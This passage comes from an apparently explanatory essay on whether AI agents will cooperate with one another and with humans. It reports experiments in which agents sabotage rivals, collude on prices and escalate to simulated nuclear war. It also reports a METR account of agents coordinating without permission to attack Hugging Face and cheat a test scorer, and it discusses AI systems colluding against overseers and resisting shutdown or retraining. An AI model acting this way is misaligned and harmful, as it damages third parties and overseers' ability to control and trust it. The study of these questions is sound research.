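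It might be impossible to separate these parts from the rest of a network. Dai answered that other AI systems with separable goals could be nearly as intelligent, and would outcompete the rest because they could merge. This argument depends on separable goals being easy to build in, which nobody has shown, and on merging giving a large advantage even while most other systems can't do it.

In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, the models ranked investments fairly consistently, but how strongly they preferred one option to another could change when the experimenters reordered the list or added a clearly worse third option. A weighted sum depends on the strength of each agent's preferences, so a ranking isn't enough. If two current models tried to merge, their shares could depend on how somebody posed the question.

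### Agents that change their own goals

An agent might also change its goals without merging, to get better treatment from others. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argued that this is likely when three conditions hold:

- The agent expects the change to give better results according to its present goals.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
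- Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

Suppose an AI system promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, the system gains nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise and refuses to help. If the system visibly changes itself so that breaking its promise would be worse for it than keeping it, Alice can trust it, and the system does better even by its original standards.

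The same ability of agents to change their own preferences can also cause conflict. Suppose two agents have to divide $100, and each gets nothing if they disagree. An agent that changes itself to prefer disagreement to any share below $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. But if both agents do this, neither gets anything. The result resembles a clash between incompatible commitments, except that the agents now actually prefer disagreement to a fair split, so they don't want to escape it.

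An agent's ability to change its goals can also make its reputation less useful to others. A person who breaks a promise may struggle to regain trust. An AI system could cheat one partner and then visibly make itself honest for the next, so it has less to lose by cheating. Others might also suspect that the system had hidden a program to restore its old goals later. Miller and colleagues expected AI systems to spend resources searching themselves for such programs, since their new goals would give them a reason to prevent the reversal.

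An agent can make several changes to its goals that each seem reasonable at the time but together lead to disaster by its original standards. Miller and colleagues imagined a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance in which each values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Both agree, because by their current standards the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The agent that began by wanting only paperclips now wants to destroy them. It could have prevented this by making itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original standards.

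The paper's title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Miller and colleagues accepted that this is true in some environments, such as one where a single system is so powerful that it needn't care what others think, but disputed the stronger claim that it is true in every environment. If any agent slightly less competitive than its rivals would die, and the agents couldn't agree to limit the competition, each would have to devote almost all of its utility function to influencing the others. The survivors might end up with nearly identical goals.

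Identical goals of this kind would not necessarily bring peace. Two agents that both want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, can cooperate, but two agents that each want their own survival can fight over resources, even though their goals have the same description. Miller and colleagues also recognised that the agents might not all become alike. If aggressive agents exploit passive ones but suffer badly when they meet each other, competition can produce a lasting mixture of both, with continued fighting among the aggressive agents.

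## How do today's AI agents behave towards one another?

The players in the games described so far know the payoffs and reason without mistakes. Language models do neither reliably, but they can write programs, read one another's code and argue about terms. Researchers can therefore now run many of these games with language models, instead of only analysing them.

### Agents that read one another's programs

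*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) had language models play a version of Tennenholtz's game. It first tested whether models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. Twelve models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, and predicted whether each would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

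That is good code reading, but an agent that misjudges one rival in eight has much weaker evidence than the proof DUPOC searches for. The question was also fairly easy. A program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may behave quite differently towards a program that reads its code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma by writing programs. The agents ran on Kimi-K2, a model with public weights. In each game, the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting alone. The agents then saw the result and the other side's code, and wrote new programs for the next game. They played ten games in a series, and each pairing of three kinds of agent played ten series. One kind had instructions only to maximise its score. A cooperative kind also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting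 its opponent, and a deceptive kind had to mislead its opponent where that helped.

All three kinds of agent generally scored best against cooperative agents. The other two kinds took only moderate advantage of them, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also calculated what would happen in a large population where kinds with above-average scores spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

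The result was less hopeful in a second game, the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. Players can take coins of their own colour without harming anyone, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Agents that simply maximised their own scores took over the population, whatever the starting mix of agents.

It is unclear how much the readable code contributed to cooperation. The programs examined the rival's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on short programs resembling tit for tat, which respond only to the rival's past moves. Repetition can support such cooperation even when code is secret, and the experiment mainly compared agents with different instructions, rather than readable programs with hidden ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledged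 that the models may have learned such strategies from their training data.

Reading code could still help in the last round, when repetition no longer deters defection. Two tit-for-tat programs get 30 points each over ten rounds. A program that cooperates nine times and then defects beats tit for tat by 32 points to 27, because tit for tat has no round left in which to retaliate. A program that read its rival's code could spot the planned defection before the first round. After a last-round defection, the agents in the experiment could at least retaliate in the next game.

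In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a language model repeatedly rewrites one player's program to get the best result against the other's code, using the scores and automatic error checks. This method solved several standard coordination games and a task where agents gather food together on a grid. The result shows that a model can fit one program to another, which would help with miscoordination. It doesn't test whether readable code can replace trust, because players have no reason to cheat in a shared task like foraging.

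Both experiments ran the programs that the players submitted, so nobody could show one program and run another. Each program was therefore binding for the length of a game. Agents in the other experiments had no such guarantee.

### Agents that can only talk

Early language models, now long out of date, were poor at even simple coordination. The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Akata and colleagues in which models often chose badly in Battle of the Sexes, a game where two people want to meet but prefer different places.

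Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of its newer Claude models. In one, between three and eight agents competed to sell goods. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit. If such sellers compete only once, each gains by undercutting the rest, which drives the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

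The agents' agreement was not binding. After Anthropic removed all direct communication between them, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Each seller could expect the others to match any price cut, which may have been enough to deter undercutting.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Claude agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives this as an example of conformity, since copies of a model in similar circumstances tend to act alike. Similarity can support cooperation in theory, but it did not help these agents. Conformity also caused trouble when agents sharing a queue for computing jobs sent requests about 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

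The post does not give the number of runs for the pricing game or the Prisoner's Dilemma, so these results show what can happen but not how often it happens. Anthropic reported two other experiments on communication in more detail.

In one experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents knew other facts that, taken together with the shared ones, made the other option better. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the experiment, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, over 400 trials per model. Because the agents wanted the same thing and could talk freely, the result supports Hanson's remark that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly,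 though people make the same mistake in similar experiments.

The other experiment tested how agents handle lies. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions. Newer models did this better. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy on the routing task fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

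Dai's argument holds only if detection improves faster than deception. But Anthropic measured only detection, because the lying scout followed a script and so did not get better at lying from one model to the next.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic also studied agents with incompatible tasks. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

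Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran software that kept shutting down the others' work, and sometimes disguised their own software as a rival's. Some trials ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce, while others never ended. Most trials with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, whereas 98% of trials with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

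The agents reached a truce when they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these trials they apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in. Cheap talk was enough for a truce, perhaps because no agent had much to gain by lying about its orders.

In several trials, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest over which version of the software performed best. This resembles the peaceful lottery for a prize that only one side can have. The losers could have gone back to sabotage, just as country A could attack after losing the roll of the die, but they accepted the result and gave up on their own users' instructions. The agents still competed over the rules of the contest. One agent working in the programming language Rust looked for a performance measure that would seem neutral but on which Rust would probably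 win.

Nobody enforced these settlements, and the agents had no binding contract or mediator with power over the outcome, so the trials can't show how they would use either. The agents also gave up little by losing a contest over programming languages. Agents that stood to lose everything they valued might not accept defeat as readily.

### Do more capable models cooperate better?

Mythos 5's record suggests that more capable agents may be more peaceful, but Anthropic warned that capability and peacefulness don't always go together. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and in some trials they then lifted the lockout and agreed to a truce. An agent that can win quickly by force has less need to negotiate, so peace depends on whether it will give up its victory.

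Progress was also uneven when groups of 10 to 80 agents worked together to build a computer game. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Those based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts, but only because they rarely edited one another's files. Only agents based on Sonnet 5, the most recent model in this experiment, shared files and still combined most of their changes. The finished games were bad with every model.

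None of these comparisons isolates the effect of stronger reasoning, because successive models differ in training as well as ability. A cleaner experiment would give one model different amounts of time to think and keep everything else the same.

Models from different developers can behave very differently in the same game. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes earlier Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, covering nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile environments, where they did very badly. These differences may come from how each developer trains its models, so greater ability might not remove them.

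Few studies directly compare AI agents with people. In the earlier common-fund experiment, the option to punish others helped people cooperate but did not help the models.

### Models in charge of states

Some researchers have given language models control of states in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the description of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Payne criticised such studies for usually relying on single decisions or very simple payoffs. The models they tested are also now old.

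Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action and announced what it intended to do. Both models then chose their real actions at the same time, from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

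| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the model reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched what it had announced | 72–75% | 50% | 72–75% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets with smaller nuclear weapons. This figure may overstate how often the models used such weapons, because it counts every action at or above that level, including some higher ones that are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a random accident built into the simulation escalated to all-out war.

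The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Threats seldom worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

On average, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude was reliable when the stakes were low, matching its announcements in 84% of cases. When the stakes were higher, it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as deliberately building trust and then exploiting it. Each side saw the other's announcement only on the following turn, after both had acted, so an announcement could affect a model's reputation but couldn't help the two sides avoid a clash on the turn it was made.

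### How far the scenario drove the results

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when the scenario had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, typically stopping at nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically reached strategic nuclear threats. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and were unprepared. Just before one attack, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted something milder. DiGiovanni's warning about relying on past behaviour in bargaining applies here too.

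Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. Other details probably encouraged aggression too. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and the other side's intelligence rated his tolerance for risk as dangerously high. Some scenarios described the aggressor's opportunity as one that might not come again, which probably helps explain why the models often reasoned that they should act before it was too late.

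The game's rules may matter even more. Each turn, the side that escalated further took territory from the other, in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, but every game had a winner and a loser. Payne describes the contest as zero-sum, so these were not conflicts in which both sides end up worse off by fighting. Payne found the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but it is less puzzling in a game where conceding moves a player closer to defeat and brings nothing in return.

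Different models behaved differently even in the same scenario. In a crisis over an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats in a 16-turn game. In another scenario, two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Each had rated the other as highly credible. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict when both sides are credibly committed to aggression. His conclusion rests on a single game, and he considered 21 games too few for firm statistical conclusions.

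### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents coordinated without permission. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended them to work separately, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated for six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on this investigation.

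Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, over 90% took part. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's project, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

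The project was to cheat on the test. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and their goal was to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. They mainly aimed to learn from the attack how the scorer worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly. The one that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and far more computing budget left. The newer agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. When METR picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newer agent. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another, but they still sometimes conflicted.

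Some agents helped the group by volunteering for experiments that could ruin their own task beyond repair. Several crashed or ended their own runs while sending back useful information. Other agents recruited those with little budget left, sometimes putting considerable pressure on them to take part.

Duclaux and colleagues cite these sacrifices as cooperation that seemed irrational for the individual agent, but the agents may not have given up much. Many thought their task was impossible, or believed they had already seen information that would disqualify them. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

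Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that an experiment would end this chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The others would gain three expected passes in total, and the agent would lose 0.02. The agent would volunteer if it valued another agent's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. If its own chance were 50%, the threshold would be 1/6. The incident therefore shows at least a little concern for the group, or obedience to other agents' requests, but it doesn't show that the agents valued one another's success as highly as their own.

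### What near-copies with a shared aim can show

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and the rest were probably all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood extremely short messages that lacked the context an outsider would need. METR suggested this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A researcher mentioned that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents, but METR did not investigate how much this mattered.

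The agents' interests also hardly clashed. One agent could pass its test without making another fail, and a general way of cheating would have helped them all. Coordination is easiest in this situation because nobody gains by breaking an agreement. Ordinary messages were enough for the agents to find one another and divide up the work.

Copies of the same model still fought when their instructions conflicted. Anthropic's three agents were also copies of one model, and they sabotaged each other until they agreed a truce or one of them won. Payne's two Claudes fought a simulated nuclear war. The settings were very different, but these results suggest that the Hugging Face agents cooperated more because they shared an aim than because they shared a model. This supports Barnett's doubt that being copies would be enough to unite AI systems.

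The agents' similarity may also have helped a mistake persist. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out an answer that would have passed the test. They did not submit it because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check. Much of the project, including the attack, was therefore an attempt to solve a problem that did not exist, and the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the error.

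METR's account has weaknesses. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR warned that they might have exaggerated how well the group was coordinated. The investigators also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. But OpenAI said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and METR notes reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

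### The missing test

None of this evidence comes from capable agents that have opposed goals, real stakes and verifiable commitments all at once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's programs were binding, but the agents played for points. Anthropic's agents had conflicting orders and could promise one another anything, but nobody could enforce those promises. The Hugging Face attack did real harm to outsiders, but the attackers were on the same side.

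A better test could use the earlier dispute in which A makes a final demand without knowing B's cost of fighting. Agents from different developers could play it after each was trained with rewards only for its own payoff, which may be the closest a language model can come to having a real stake. In some games B could prove its cost. In others A could also commit to a moderate demand, and in a third set both sides could try to commit to demands at the same time. People could play the same games for money.

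The theory predicts that proof alone would give B no reason to disclose, that A's binding promise would prevent the war, and that imperfect devices for locking in demands would lead to frequent fights. An experiment like this would show whether trained agents behave as predicted and whether they do better than people with the same tools.

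## Would peace among AI systems include humans?

An agreement that benefits everyone who makes it can still be terrible for somebody who had no part in it. Suppose A and B are AI systems that own 20 units of resources each, and C is a group of people who own 60. If A and B attacked C together, the attack would destroy a third of what C owns, and A and B would share the other 40 units. But each would have to send away the forces that guard its own property. As long as neither trusts the other not to rob it, neither attacks and C is safe.

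Now suppose A and B can bind themselves to leave each other alone and to split what they take.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Binding agreement between A and B | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

A and B never fight, and their agreement is a Pareto improvement if only the two of them count. It also destroys 20 units and ruins C.

C could offer A and B 45 units to leave it alone. C would rather give up 45 units than lose 60, and A and B would rather have 45 than 40. But unless A and B can also make a binding commitment to C, they can take the 45 and then come back for the remaining 15, so C gains nothing by giving up the units.

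### Why people might have no part in the agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI, expect people to end up in C's position. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that several AI systems of similar ability could keep the peace among themselves without including people. They call it a hard question whether there will be several such systems, since one might dominate the rest or several might merge.

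Two AI systems might inspect each other's minds to check that neither plans to cheat. If that is too hard, they might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly oversee building a third system that both trust. To take part, humans would have to propose a trustworthy design or tell which of the AI systems' proposals would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are very unlikely to be able to do either.

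They also see no reason why AI systems that respect one another's property would respect human property. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief among other farmers. An AI system could likewise take what people own without making other AI systems think it would steal from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how little a legal title might be worth by imagining a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice also make the important decisions, by running over a board with the options written on it. Nobody could predict when the humans would revolt, but they would surely end up with almost all the real power.

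The comparison leaves out that mice did not design humans, whereas people design AI systems and could try to make them law-abiding. This helps only if developers can control their systems' goals, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

The point about the farmer is strongest if AI systems can inspect one another's inner workings. A system that could judge a rival only by its conduct might treat a theft from humans as a warning that the rival would steal from it too, but a system that could inspect the rival would know whether it stole only from humans.

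### Would AI systems with different goals still ally?

Some people hope that a variety of AI systems would limit one another's power, as the branches of the US government are supposed to. The government's arrangement relies on politicians finding it hard to collude, but AI systems may find it much easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum essay, argues that AI systems would join forces even if they disliked one another's goals. One of its arguments is that very good reasoners would come to think alike. Each could then predict the others well enough to join a conspiracy without exchanging messages, while people, who reason differently, would be left out. DiGiovanni's doubts about bargaining apply here, because agents that share a theory of rational choice can still make incompatible demands.

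The essay's main, simpler argument is that communication let rival colonial powers divide other people's land between them even though they fought one another. It imagines a member of a tribe who tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, but their representatives meet constantly and understand each other's hints, so they soon discover his plan. Each can then make the other a better offer than his, in meetings he doesn't attend.

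History offers some support. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. But weaker parties did not always lose everything. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, although it had to give up territory to both.

In the three-party example, C can outbid B for A's support. B can offer A at most the 40 units that would survive an attack. C still has all 60 if there is no attack, so it could offer A 41 units for protection and keep 19. But A has to trust C to hand over the 41 units and C has to trust A not to take the rest. If A and B can make binding promises to each other but not to C, A may accept B's smaller offer.

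The first reply to the essay objects instead that some AI systems might partly share human goals and could ally with humanity, as the democracies allied with each other in the Second World War. The systems that share no human goals might then form an opposing alliance. Humans would at least have some AI systems on their side in negotiations, though this assumes that developers get some of the goals partly right.

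A related idea is to build many AI systems that each approximate human values but make different mistakes. If the mistakes were independent and the systems had equal bargaining power, the mistakes might cancel out in any agreement the systems reached. But systems trained in similar ways would probably share many mistakes.

### When one AI system checks another

Cooperation between AI systems can also be unwelcome on a much smaller scale. Developers may ask one system to review another's work or report its misconduct. People who use one AI system to check another are like the police in the traditional Prisoner's Dilemma story, who question two suspects separately and want them to betray each other.

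Suppose each of two reviewers misses one serious fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one serious fault in a hundred gets past both. But a second reviewer that approves whatever the first approves adds no protection, and the people relying on it may not notice.

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these arrangements to a city where children rule over warring factions of sociopaths. The children reward anyone who reports a plot, but this works only until the factions can seize the treasure that pays for the rewards. The incentive to seize power would be strongest when AI systems were helping people build a superhuman AI that shared human goals, because its completion would end the other systems' chances of gaining power.

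This argument concerns systems more capable than today's, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can already work together when their developer intended them to work separately. Developers can make collusion harder by using reviewers with different origins and limiting what each knows about the wider task. These precautions take time and money, so developers may skip them unless they are worried about collusion.

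### Could the AI systems' own law protect people?

Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. Most people would want good products at low prices, people they liked, and protection from theft and violence. They would not look for a nation whose inhabitants were weak or shared their answers to a survey about values. Hanson thinks people should judge future robots the same way.

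Hanson wants robots to be productive and law-abiding while they are not vastly more capable than people, so that both sides gain from trade. Later, when people have few useful skills left to offer, they will be like someone choosing a country to retire to, and will need the robots to respect their property. Hanson hopes the robots will do so if they use the same law among themselves as with people. Human property might then buy a comfortable life even if it were a small part of a very rich economy.

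*Seek Peace, Not Values* says that modest savings could ensure that many descendants survive, as long as property rights are safe. Savings that earn 3% a year above inflation grow about nineteenfold in a century.

A commenter on Hanson's first post pointed out that if developers can make robots value the law, they could presumably give them other good values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a forum reply to Hanson, accepts that it matters little whether other people want for themselves what you want for yourself, but argues that an AI system that wanted you to get what you want would be far better than one that merely traded with you.

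Whether AI systems would use one law for everybody depends on what they gain from it. Suppose B, in the three-party example, thinks there is a probability *q* that after they attack C, A will turn on B and take everything it has. Joining the attack is then worth 40(1 − *q*) to B, which is more than the 20 units it already has only if *q* is below 0.5. If *q* is higher, B has reason to defend a law that protects everyone. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI, similarly argues that AI systems would benefit from such rights as protection against one another as well as against people.

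But if A and B can bind themselves to each other, *q* is close to zero and B joins the attack. The tools that would let AI systems make peace with one another could therefore reduce their need for a law that also covers people.

People might still do fairly well without equal standing. Pet cats get food, affection and medical care from humans but have no say in whether they are spayed. People may also have some influence early on, because AI systems with roughly human intelligence might not be much better than people at cooperating. Evolution has made humans good at understanding one another, and developers have mostly focused on other skills in AI systems. People could use that time to get some of their values into whatever agreement the AI systems reach, but nobody knows how long that period would last.

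### Why war between AI and humanity could be especially likely

If people and AI systems are not bound by the same laws, they may have to bargain as rival states do. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. A far stronger system would have practically no reason to bargain with people.

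Humans and AI systems could easily disagree about who would win a war between them. Developers often measure AI systems by the share of test questions they answer correctly, and nobody knows how to convert such a score into a chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The fighting might be over computer networks, and biological weapons might have no effect on the AI side.

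This uncertainty would not cause war if both sides reached the same estimate. Goldstein doubts they would, because AI systems may analyse evidence very differently from people. Many people may also assume that AI systems will never be more than obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain. As in the earlier $100 example, if both sides are confident enough of winning, no division can satisfy them both.

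Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly improve themselves. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts gradually, which makes sudden jumps especially dangerous. Some of the bargains that people and AI systems would most want would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken AI systems in every later dispute, and letting AI systems improve themselves would do the same to people.

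If war does break out, it may be hard to limit. In Goldstein's model, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

States often manage this with the help of focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Focal points work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. But AI systems may have no civilians or cities that humans could offer to spare in return for their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities, so attacking them would kill people.

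Some of these problems would also arise between two AI systems, which could be just as opaque to each other and grow just as suddenly. But the two systems would have similar things to lose, so they might find it easier to agree on limits.

| Cause of war | Goldstein's remedies |
|---|---|
| Disagreement about who would win | Better tests of military abilities, war games, research into how AI systems work internally, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do |
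| Sudden shifts in power | Limits on how fast AI systems improve, and on their use to improve AI |
| Missing focal points | Separate civilian and military AI systems, a physical territory for AI such as Antarctica, and published lists matching each human city to a computing cluster that people would destroy in return |

Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight one another. To make it harder for AI systems to act together, he proposes building them in very different ways and tying them to existing countries.

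Some of these remedies conflict with each other. An AI state in Antarctica would have a border that both sides could respect, but AI systems could also organise through its government. If AI systems all reasoned like people, people could predict them more easily, but so could other AI systems. Limits on how fast AI improves would require rival companies and governments to trust one another first.

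### Would legal rights give AI systems a reason to trade?

Goldstein also proposes trade as a remedy, which he has studied with the law professor Peter Salib. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would leave people and AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are those in the earlier table multiplied by 1,000, and attacking replaces defecting.

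A company owns its AI system and can do what it likes with it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to shut the system down or retrain it. A capable system has reason to resist, and governments would take the company's side. Threatening the system with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

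The table below shows the payoffs if a law against deleting AI systems makes obedience bearable for them, though they still have to work mostly for their owners. Each cell lists the AI systems' payoff first.

| | People exploit AI systems | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In the only equilibrium, people exploit the AI systems and the AI systems obey. This peace is odd because the AI systems would do better by attacking if people left them alone instead.

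The arrangement is also fragile, because it needs more than 4,000 points to divide. The AI systems must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting. Here there are 5,000 points, the amount a lone attacker would win. If a lone attacker would win only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. Salib and Goldstein add that AI systems would have little reason to believe in such a law, since every improvement in their treatment leaves people worse off.

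They therefore propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the victims could not sue afterwards. But courts could enforce billions of small bargains, in which people might trade computing power for a cure that AI systems find for a disease. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and an attack would end all of them.

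Suppose trade is worth 150 points a year to each side, and each side values every year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth 150 / 0.05 = 3,000 points. This raises the value of peace to 6,000, which is more than the 5,000 from a lone attack. If each side discounted the future by 10% a year, trade would be worth only 1,500 points, and a lone attack would still be worth more than peace. Even at the 5% rate, a side that expects an attack does best to attack too, so in this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

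The proposal works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could have something to sell for longer than many expect, even if AI systems become better at every task. Suppose an AI system can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour. It gives up 10 units of research for each repair it does, so it gains by paying a person anything less than that per repair, however slowly the person works. This advantage would disappear if the system could cheaply build another machine to do the repairs.

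Salib and Goldstein don't claim that trade would restrain AI systems strong enough to reliably overpower humanity. They also treat all AI systems as a single player. If there are several, each will compare its gains from trade with the share of people's property it would get by seizing it. In the three-party example, trade would protect C only if it were worth more than 20 units to both A and B, or to at least one of them if neither could attack alone.

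Rights could also make AI systems easier to govern, because a system that owns property has something to lose, and courts can fine it. But some experts worry that rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict, and that courts have developed principles for balancing them, which they could extend to AI systems. However, an AI system that could resist being switched off might also be able to ignore a court's ruling.
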